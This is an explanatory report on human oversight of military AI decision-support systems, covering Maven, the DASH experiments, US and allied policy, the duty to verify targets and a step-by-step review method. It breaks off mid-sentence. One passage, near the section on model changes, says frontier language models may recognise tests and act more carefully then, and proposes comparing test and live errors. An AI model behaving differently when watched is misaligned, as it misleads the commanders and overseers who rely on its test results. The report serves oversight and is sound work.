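# Human oversight of military AI recommendations: checking and auditing machine advice, and taking control when networks fail

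## What AI systems recommend to commanders and what oversight of them requires

Human oversight of military AI recommendations means checking, recording and, where necessary, overruling the advice that software gives commanders. This software, called a decision-support system, analyses data and proposes targets, plans or priorities, which a human accepts or rejects. A recommendation is any output that proposes an action, or a label that could prompt one, such as the word "launcher" beside a vehicle in a satellite image. A decision-support system does not fire weapons itself, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human input.

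Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees. Developers now train them on data. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) place these systems within the observe-orient-decide-act loop, American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making in combat. In the first two steps, the software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. In the third, it generates and ranks courses of action. Wood and colleagues warn against treating these systems as one technology. A model that recognises tanks in a video and a model that drafts a briefing fail in different ways, and a criticism of one may not apply to the other. An overseer therefore has to know which component produced each output.

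### From sensor data to an order

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon initiative that initially applied AI to drone footage. Its main builder is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, company documents and published interviews.

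The process starts with data feeds, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Analysts once had to consult these sources on separate systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Maven fuses the feeds by laying them over a single map that also shows the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.

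Computer-vision models then search the imagery for possible targets. When a model finds one, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The box is already a recommendation, and an analyst has to confirm or correct its label. When a user selects the object, an algorithm proposes and ranks weapons that could reach it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

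Demonstrations make the procedure look shorter than it is. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, in which the software sends each request up the chain of command for approval before a unit fires. The software also adapts its display to each user's role and security clearance, so the officer who approves a strike may see less than the analyst who proposed it.

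The military first added language models to Maven in late 2024, when it connected Anthropic's Claude. An officer can ask a question about the fused data in plain English and receive an answer with proposed courses of action. A former chief technology officer of the programme has said that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Klare reports that commanders use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, to rank them by strategic importance, and to draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a further development, a tool built from software agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own.

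A language model's output is harder to review than a yellow box on an image, because an analyst can look at the spot the box marks but has no such spot to check for a paragraph about what an enemy commander intends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can state errors confidently and invent justifications for them. Suppliers may also have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. After a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, a measure that Anthropic has challenged in court.

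The military reports gains in speed and staffing. Probasco found that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before. According to Task & Purpose, Stanley declared under oath that the military had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

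These figures give an idea of how little attention each recommendation may get. Army leaders hope firing units will one day choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people split that work, with one person per target and no other duties, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds. The figures don't measure accuracy, because the Scarlet Dragon exercises end with live fire at practice targets and a count of strikes includes the mistaken ones.

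### What "human control" asks of a person

Governments describe the human part in this process with several phrases that sound alike and ask for different things.

"Human in the loop" means that the system cannot proceed until a person approves. A click is enough to count as approval, and software that only advises meets this standard by definition. "Human on the loop" means that the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress describes weapons of this kind, which operate under human supervision and can be overridden but need no further input to select and engage a target. The supervisor has to pay attention and react quickly, because the attack goes ahead unless they stop it. In practice the two arrangements can become similar. An officer who clicks to approve every item on a fast-moving list is doing much the same work as a supervisor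 on the loop.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment well before an attack, when deciding where and when to use the weapon, so each shot does not need separate approval. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, which leaves open how much judgment is appropriate.

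British policy, in Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". According to an article comparing allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, the wider British framework also speaks of "meaningful human control", to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the British wording, someone must supervise how a unit uses the system, and how closely they do so depends on the setting. NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility, which means that a person must be able to answer for the result.

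"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding standard. Forty-two states called for it in September 2025 at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It requires a person to actually make the decision, not just be present. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies the idea to decision support as well, and asks that operations stay within a speed and scale users can mentally handle and that decisions on force be deliberate and informed. Approving a recommendation after only a glance would not meet that standard. NATO's science organisation reached a related conclusion in January 2026. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) summarises it as saying that control depends on people, machines and institutions together and needs attention throughout a system's life. The NATO researchers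 list 17 approaches, from technical design to organisational training. If they are right, no officer can provide meaningful control alone when approving a recommendation.

The United Nations has also begun to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons. General Assembly resolution 80/58, of December 1, 2025, led to informal exchanges among states and other parties in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist.

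### The gap in the American rules

Directive 3000.09 may govern the missile fired at a target, but not the list that put the target in front of an officer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact, which they think is mistaken. Commentators sometimes credit the directive with more than it contains. For example, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, write that it mandates human involvement in every engagement of AI-based systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on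 what the directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", means.

No American statute or strategy appears to have closed the gap by early December 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the enacted defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains a framework for assessing AI models, a steering committee on the future of AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Assessing a model before use is valuable, but it does not settle what an officer must do with the model's advice. Meanwhile, executive policy has pushed for speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", and Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order to the same effect in June.

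The Pentagon has also revised its joint doctrine on targeting. According to Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, the April 2026 changes include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint publication changed and mentions 50 revised definitions; the Air Force's version also gained requirements on reducing civilian harm. The claim about AI initiating actions needs a better source than a vendor's blog before anyone relies on it.

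In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved language for the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists the activities covered as operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

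The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, from the same month, would attach specific requirements to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention or termination, include a fail-safe route to manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Both texts were committee proposals. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include such guardrails. The U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on December 8.

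### The duty to verify

The law of war binds the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use, so it already covers an officer who acts on a machine's advice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, to take constant care to spare civilians, and to assess the harm an attack is likely to do to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the same precautions as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

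The duty to verify under Article 57 extends only to what is "feasible". A later treaty on conventional weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including military considerations. Article 57 does not mention software or specify how many sources an officer must consult. But if a recent image from another sensor is available and there is time to look at it, looking is feasible, and the duty covers it. Verification means checking a recommendation against evidence that does not depend on the system that made it, so a confidence score of 0.94 from that system does not replace looking at the image.

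Human Rights Watch goes further, arguing that an armed force that chooses a fast method of attack, and so leaves itself little time to verify, cannot use lack of time as an excuse. It cites legal scholarship to support this, but no court ruling. A military lawyer could reply that speed has military value and that the definition of "feasible" takes such value into account. This reply has some force when the enemy controls the timing, as with a mobile launcher that is about to move, but much less when the attacker does, as with a fixed building on a list of a thousand.

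A Pentagon manual on target development warns, in bold type, that a lack of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*). This standard of due diligence, too, applies to people, whether they work from paper maps or from Maven.

### Whether advice leaves the decision with the officer

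Defenders of decision support say it keeps humans in charge. American military leaders have repeatedly promised that people will still make the final decision on whether to strike. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, offers a stronger argument. He said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. If a machine gathers the data, the same people can spend more of their time on analysis. Probasco adds that errors could enter the manual process at many points, from collecting data to matching munitions. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, though it gives no error rates for the old method or the new one.

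Whether the benefit arrives depends on how commanders use the time they save. Judging by the headline figures, a good part of it seems to go toward cutting staff and adding targets instead. Clark observes that conventional planning had built-in checks and balances because it brought together many people with different expertise. Some of the 2,000 people in the old comparison presumably only moved data between systems, but others were in a position to notice a mistake.

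The opposing view is that a system's advice can settle a decision before an officer considers it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which a system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. After learning that the target is about to move, the analyst asks again, this time only for weapons already in the area. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the added risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. All three exercise real judgment, but the software determined which targets headed the list and what estimate of civilian harm they had to weigh. By this point they are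 no longer asking whether they have the right target, only whether to accept a larger blast.

Annett and Giordano describe the same shift in general terms, with the human turning from decision-maker into supervisor as software ranks and narrows the options. They also warn that the military may never discover a mistake if it judges the effects of a strike through the same data systems that proposed it. Fecteau, a serving US lieutenant colonel, fears that reviewers will increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". Part of the reason is automation bias, the habit of following machine advice more than its accuracy warrants.

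Critics most often cite Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had produced tens of thousands of names of suspected fighters. It also reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each name and often checked only that the target was male. One officer described the role as a rubber stamp. The Israeli military answered that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that the magazine's figures are baseless. The figures remain disputed. The Cove's article argues that its central point holds either way, because the review was inadequate by the magazine's account, and by the military's it was adequate but left no record that an outsider could examine.

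The two views can be reconciled, because one concerns who may refuse a recommendation and the other concerns whether anyone does. An officer can have full authority to refuse recommendations and still add nothing by reviewing them. To find out whether a unit's reviewers add anything, an inspector would need to know how often they reject recommendations and whether the rejected ones were wrong. A unit that approves 99 of every 100 recommendations may have excellent software or inattentive reviewers, and an inspector can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

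### What an overseer needs

Human Rights Watch interprets the law of war as assuming a decision-maker who has the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. For an officer who reviews machine advice, these requirements amount to information, time and competence. The job itself also requires authority and a working alternative.

The reviewer needs some information from outside the system. Otherwise, they may be applying the law to an account of the situation that is wrong in ways the screen does not show. They also need to know where each piece of data came from, when it was collected and who last confirmed it. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war showed that reading an outdated map carefully does not reveal its errors.

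The software itself puts more strain on time than on any other condition for oversight. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this concern from a September hearing in Washington. The Cove's article illustrates it with a scene in an allied headquarters at 2:47 in the morning. A partner nation's system recommends a target, and there are 90 seconds to authorise it, of which the legal officer has 30 to give advice. Nobody in the room has met the people who built up the intelligence over the previous sixteen hours.

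Competent operators know both the task and where the tool fails. CSET recommends that operators train on a system's limits, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an exam for their role. An analyst who has never seen a vision model mislabel a vehicle has little reason to double-check its labels.

Authority means the reviewer can reject or delay a recommendation, and superiors accept this as part of the work. The Cove's article reminds its readers, "You can say no", which suggests some of them doubt it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the chain of command to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates the target. That helps only if the person can also stop the engagement.

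Oversight also requires a way to work without the system, which is the easiest condition to overlook. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to a system erodes the skill of doing the assessment without it. The unit may also have too few people. A cell of 20 that does the work of 2,000 with Maven cannot call in the other 1,980 when the system fails or an officer stops trusting it. Unless the unit has decided beforehand which tasks it will do by hand and which it will drop, officers who reject the system's advice will have no way to work without it.

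## Deciding in advance which advice may be used, and under what conditions

Before a unit starts using a decision-support system, its commander has to decide what the system may advise on and when the staff should disregard its advice. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software, so much of this work in American forces falls to commanders. They need to define the task, find out under what conditions the system has been tested, and compare it with trained people doing the same task unaided. They then rank its possible errors by how much harm they could do and write down who may accept, reject or suspend its advice.

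### The task and the tested conditions

The task should be defined narrowly enough to test. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) contrast a tool that calculates which areas a sniper can see from a point with the all-purpose "battle buddy" shown in some company demonstrations. The battle buddy identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. Testers can compare the sniper tool's output with the terrain, but they can't anticipate everything an operator might ask of a battle buddy. Operators are also likely to use the battle buddy for untested tasks because it answers in ordinary English.

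Predictions need particular care. A ballistic missile's point of impact can be calculated from physical laws and direct measurements, but whether a town will rise up depends on intentions that no sensor records, and there are few past cases to learn from. The wording also affects how an officer reads a prediction like this. "There is a 90 percent chance of an uprising" encourages the officer to act, whereas "unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with these indicators" lets the officer ask whether this town resembles those cases.

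AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, which Probasco and colleagues call a context shift. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe a military equivalent, in which an image classifier trained on sharp pictures receives only blurred ones in combat. They warn that tools to detect such failures automatically mostly don't exist yet, and that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. A rule such as "accept any answer with confidence above 0.9" therefore gives little protection.

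Limits are safer when they are based on things the staff can observe without the system, such as the place, season, sensor in use or weather. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark compiled with 49 specialists, suggests limits by area, period and type of target. It also recommends identifying in advance the uses for which a system is unsuitable.

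### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some of the few direct comparisons between machine and human planning. In 2025 it held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Teams of programmers, mostly from companies, built tools for one step of battle management, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of people working unaided. The steps come from an Air Force model that, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, maps more than 50 decision points in command and control.

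DASH-1, in April, focused on working out which actions against an object, such as a target, are possible, permissible and desirable. The Air Force said the tools made this seven times faster. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the model, told reporters that after a week of coding, machine errors were "on par with human error", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense.

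The summer experiment, DASH-2, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The department again described the machines' accuracy as on par with humans'.

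Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, was more reserved. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him as saying that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. A reviewer who doesn't know the weapon would miss a mistake like that, because the plan looks reasonable. Claude attributed the errors partly to developers having only two weeks to build the tools.

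The two accounts are compatible. If software errs as often as people do but produces many times more plans, its reviewers will also face many times more bad ones. The Department of War mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. A batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid recommendations at 70 percent, and still 600 at 90 percent.

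In DASH-3, in September, the tools had to generate fuller plans, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the systems generated plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same description. The organisers observed no hallucinations, the incorrect or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce.

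### What the DASH-3 scores leave open

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave many of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97 percent figure is for the best of six companies' tools, and the published accounts give no scores for the other five. The winning company had reworked the briefing spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could process, and a headquarters at war may not have anyone free to do that.

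The organisers deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training. The planners had an hour for problems that spanned several domains of warfare, after reading about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. The 48 percent therefore measures how people coped with unfamiliar work under stress. It is a poor substitute for the baseline a commander needs, which is how often trained people get the same task right without the system, under the same conditions. An experienced team might have scored much higher. Commanders still need a baseline, because a new capability has to be "measured against something", as Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, commander of the squadron that hosted the experiments, told SIGNAL Media.

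It is also unclear what "viable" means. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but in its public accounts it does not give the criteria or say whether the evaluators knew which plans came from machines. The combat was simulated, so a viable plan was one that evaluators thought would work. The exercise used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and the organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The accounts do not mention an opponent jamming links or corrupting the data. According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

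The most serious omission for oversight is a score for people reviewing the machine's plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A commander would want to know how many faulty plans reviewers catch and how many sound ones they spoil.

The 2026 experiments were more realistic but have not yet filled these gaps. In May the Air Force chained together three tools from different developers, one for each of the 2025 tasks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the software. The data were still being analyzed, and Ohlund described only early trends in speed and the number of options. Chaining tools also compounds their errors. If each tool is right 97 percent of the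 time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 91 percent of cases. If each is right 90 percent of the time, that falls to about 73 percent.

In July the Air Force compared baseline runs with runs that used companies' tools, and changed the rules of engagement during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for how many of the plans were viable.

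### Turning test results into a written limit

An invented example shows how a commander could use better data. Suppose an air wing is about to adopt a weapon-matching tool like those in DASH-2. The wing's staff give the tool 400 daytime problems with fixed land targets. Trained planners solve the same problems without the tool, and experienced weapons officers judge all the answers without knowing which ones came from the tool.

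| Cloud over the target | Problems | Valid answers from the tool | Valid answers from planners alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 288 (96%) | 270 (90%) |
| Broken | 60 | 51 (85%) | 53 (88%) |
| Overcast | 40 | 22 (55%) | 34 (85%) |
| All | 400 | 361 (90%) | 357 (89%) |

The table shows that the tool is better than the planners in clear skies but much worse under overcast. A commander who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the tool is slightly better overall and allow it everywhere. Forty problems is a small sample, but a gap of 30 percentage points is wide enough to act on.

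The staff then rank the errors by severity. Suppose that nine of the tool's 12 failures in clear skies would have wasted a weapon, and three involved a warhead too large for a target near houses. Those three are only 1 percent of the clear-sky answers, but they are the ones that could kill civilians, so the staff should check the warhead separately in any weather. The ranking helps the staff decide where to spend extra time, but they still have a legal duty to verify the target itself, however rare the error.

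The resulting order might read:

> Version 4.2 of the tool may propose weapons for fixed land targets by day. When the sky is clear, a qualified weapons officer may accept a proposal after checking the warhead's effects against the distance to the nearest civilians. Under broken cloud, the officer must also confirm that the weapon's guidance will work in the reported weather. If the sky is overcast, it is night, or the latest weather report is more than an hour old, planners choose weapons without the tool.

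Night is outside the limit because all the test problems were set in daytime. The clause about old weather reports covers cases where nobody knows whether conditions are still within the tested range. The reports have to come from a source other than the tool, because otherwise the same fault could affect both the advice and the check.

Now suppose that the sky clouds over at two in the afternoon, with 50 strikes still to come on the tool's proposals. The duty officer suspends the tool for that area. The staff also withdraw the 50 proposals, including any that an officer has already accepted, because the proposals were based on clear skies. Planners rework them, starting with the earliest strikes. At the human pace in DASH-2, three plans in 16 minutes, one team would need almost four and a half hours to produce one plan per target, so the order should also specify which targets the wing will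 postpone or drop. When the sky clears, the officer named in the order can let the staff use the tool again without a new test, because conditions are back within the tested range. If the wing moves to a region with frequent dust storms, the tool needs testing there first.

### Who may accept, reject or suspend advice

Probasco and colleagues compare these limits to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or loosen as a situation changes. They want every deployment of a decision-support system to be reversible. In practice, the order has to assign each power to a post. Any qualified reviewer should be able to reject a recommendation without first proving it wrong, and the officer on duty should be able to suspend the tool without asking permission. Extending its use to new conditions should require a more senior commander's signature, because an unjustified extension can send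 a weapon to the wrong place, while an unnecessary suspension usually causes delay. Taking over a task that the system performs is a bigger step than suspending its advice and needs its own thresholds.

Deciding who may accept a recommendation is harder when the plan combines several kinds of force. Ohlund noted in 2026 that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the options for a general. If software proposes an airstrike together with a cyberattack, the order should name who approves each part. Otherwise an officer might approve the whole plan with one click and exceed their authority.

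The order should also describe what each person does instead of relying on phrases such as "human on the loop". Ohlund uses that phrase when the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and a person takes the final decisions. By the usual definition, that is "in the loop". Allied officers working under the same order could easily interpret the phrase differently.

Limits can also loosen under pressure without any change to the software. Probasco and colleagues cite the disputed press report that Israeli forces used the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel under extensive oversight before October 2023 and with far less afterwards. A signature requirement would make someone answerable for such a change, though it would not prevent it.

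### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. In the DASH-2 case, one adjustment would have raised validity by more than 20 percentage points, and a careless adjustment could presumably lower it by as much. During the May 2026 experiment, developers sat behind the operators and changed their tools as the trial went on. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the volume and quality of plans increased remarkably in the second week. This is a good way to develop software, but it means the first-week results apply to versions of the tools that have since been replaced.

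The AutoPractices Project's toolkit recommends retesting a system after every update and deciding beforehand how long it may run without a new test. After the Pentagon ordered Claude removed, for example, any unit that had tested a product containing it would have needed to test the replacement. The time limit is useful even if the software stays the same, because the enemy, the terrain and the incoming data all change. The toolkit also warns against trusting vendors' claims too much.

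The air wing in the example could save its 400 problems and rerun them on each new version, comparing results row by row. It should not share the problems with the developers, who might otherwise tune the tool to them and raise its score without improving its advice in the field. The wing should also retest the tool when it gets a new sensor feed.

Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose ones, sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in service. This is a serious concern with a language-model agent that drafts plans and uses other software, but a minor one with a narrow weapon-matching program. A unit can reduce the problem by running the model on real staff traffic for some weeks before anyone acts on its output, then comparing its errors with those it made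 in tests. The model may still distinguish testing from real use, so a cautious commander would give it narrower permissions than its test scores alone seem to justify.

### The CSET proposals and the cost in speed

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a later version of the work by Probasco and colleagues, recommends five measures: criteria for when and where to use a system, operator training and qualification, regular unit certification, a Responsible AI Officer in military units, and incident records. All five concern people and procedures, because the researchers regard humans as the last line of defence however much engineers improve the systems. They argue largely from existing military practice, such as weapons-safety programmes, and report no trial in which the measures reduced errors.

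Criteria for use have the most direct support because they could catch errors like the DASH-2 cloud error. But they depend on training. The order in the example works only if the weapons officer knows which guidance systems fail in cloud, which a course on the software's menus would not teach. The 2024 paper therefore recommends practical experience as well as classroom study. Unit certification would test whether the staff and the software work well together, which the published DASH-3 scores do not show.

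The Responsible AI Officer would teach colleagues about the system, pass on news of faults and report incidents to a higher authority. Britain has a precedent of sorts in its Responsible AI Senior Officers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) covers their work. An officer inside a unit would be closer to the daily work but more exposed to pressure. If the commander whose unit made the mistake also writes the officer's appraisal, the officer has a reason to keep quiet. Reporting to someone outside the unit would help, as would the power to suspend the system.

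The main objection to all of this is that it takes time, and an enemy with fewer checks may act first. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, American forces plan their daily air missions over a 72-hour cycle, and software might cut one stage, aircraft scheduling, from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including review. The objection is most persuasive against repeated testing, because updates can arrive faster than a unit can evaluate them, and security approval for classified networks may already take months. Overly strict limits also reduce accuracy. In the example, banning the tool in clear skies would leave the wing with slower planning and more errors.

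Criteria for use take less time to apply, since the staff write them beforehand and need only moments to look up the cloud cover. On the DASH-3 figures, an officer could spend 18 minutes checking a machine's plan and still finish as soon as a human planner would have. That margin disappears if the officer has to check every option the software generates. In DASH-2, people needed 16 minutes, and the software produced ten plans. Checking all ten in 16 minutes would allow about a minute and a half per plan, and checking 300 solutions to a problem would allow about three seconds each. A commander who wants to keep both the speed and the checks should therefore limit how many options the software gives a reviewer.

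## Checking a recommendation before acting on it

Written limits keep a system from advising on tasks it is not fit for, but a reviewer still has to check the recommendations that fall within those limits. In practice this check has six steps. They spell out what an officer should do in front of a screen, which the usual advice to "trust but verify" leaves out. In an invented example, a decision-support system draws a box around a long vehicle in a walled yard, labels it a missile launcher with a confidence of 0.94, and proposes a strike.

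1. Restate the claim. The reviewer writes down what has to be true for the strike to make sense: "The vehicle in this yard is a missile launcher, it belongs to the enemy, and it is there now." The image supports the first part at best. A bad answer repeats the screen ("target confirmed, 0.94") or names the action instead of the claim ("strike the launcher").
2. Open the sources behind it. The reviewer looks at the image and reads the reports themselves, not the system's summary of them. "Three sources agree" is a bad answer from someone who has opened none of them. So is a source that turns out to be the system's own earlier output, such as a database entry that yesterday's box created.
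3. Read their dates. What matters is when a sensor or a person last observed the vehicle, which may be long before the date on the file. "The database is current" is a bad answer, because it gives the date of the last update and not of the last look. Outdated data of this kind lay behind the Minab school strike. A bridge from last year's image is probably still there, but a launcher can leave in minutes.
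4. Seek evidence from a different origin. This could be another type of sensor, or a person who has seen the yard and doesn't know what label the system gave it. Asking the same system again is a bad answer, and so is running a second model on the same image.
5. Look for what would show the claim false. The reviewer asks what else looks like this from above, perhaps a crane lorry or a decoy, and what should then be visible nearby. "Nothing contradicts it" is a bad answer if nobody has looked, or if cloud would have hidden the contradiction.
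6. Decide, defer or reject. A reviewer who defers names the missing evidence, the person who will get it and the deadline. Deferring without a deadline is a bad answer, because the target stays on the list until somebody less careful picks it up. Accepting because the queue is long is worse.

Reading the dates takes a minute or two. Finding evidence from a different origin usually takes the longest, but some arithmetic shows why it is worth the time.

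### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one object in every 100 in an area is a launcher, and that an image model flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. A flag from this model is right about 48 percent of the time, though many people would guess about 90 percent. The other objects outnumber the launchers 99 to one, so even a small error rate produces many false flags.

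We can now add an airborne radar that works independently of the image model. It recognises 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 5 percent of other objects for launchers. This gives the following results for 10,000 objects.

| Evidence | Launchers | Other objects | Chance that the object is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| The model flags it | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| The model flags it and the radar agrees | 72 | 5 | 94% |
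| The model flags it and the radar disagrees | 18 | 94 | 16% |

A reviewer can do the same calculation with odds. Before any evidence, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. The model is 90 times as likely to flag a launcher as it is to flag another object, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. The radar's agreement multiplies them by 16, which is 80 percent divided by 5 percent. The final odds are about 14.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 94 percent.

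The reviewer might instead check a partner headquarters' target list, whose entries were copied from the database that holds the model's flags. The vehicle is on that list whether it is a launcher or a crane, so finding it there doesn't change the odds. The reviewer has a second document for the file, but the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is still 48 percent.

The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common launchers are in the area. If the unit moves to an area where only one object in 1,000 is a launcher, a flag from the same model is right about 8 percent of the time, and confirmation from the radar raises that to only 59 percent. Reviewers seldom know how many launchers an area contains, so these figures are rough, but they show that a flag for something rare needs more supporting evidence than a flag for something common.

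### Sources that share their errors

Most pairs of sources are neither fully independent nor copies of each other. A camouflage net may fool two different cameras, and two analysts may have learned from the same faulty handbook. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

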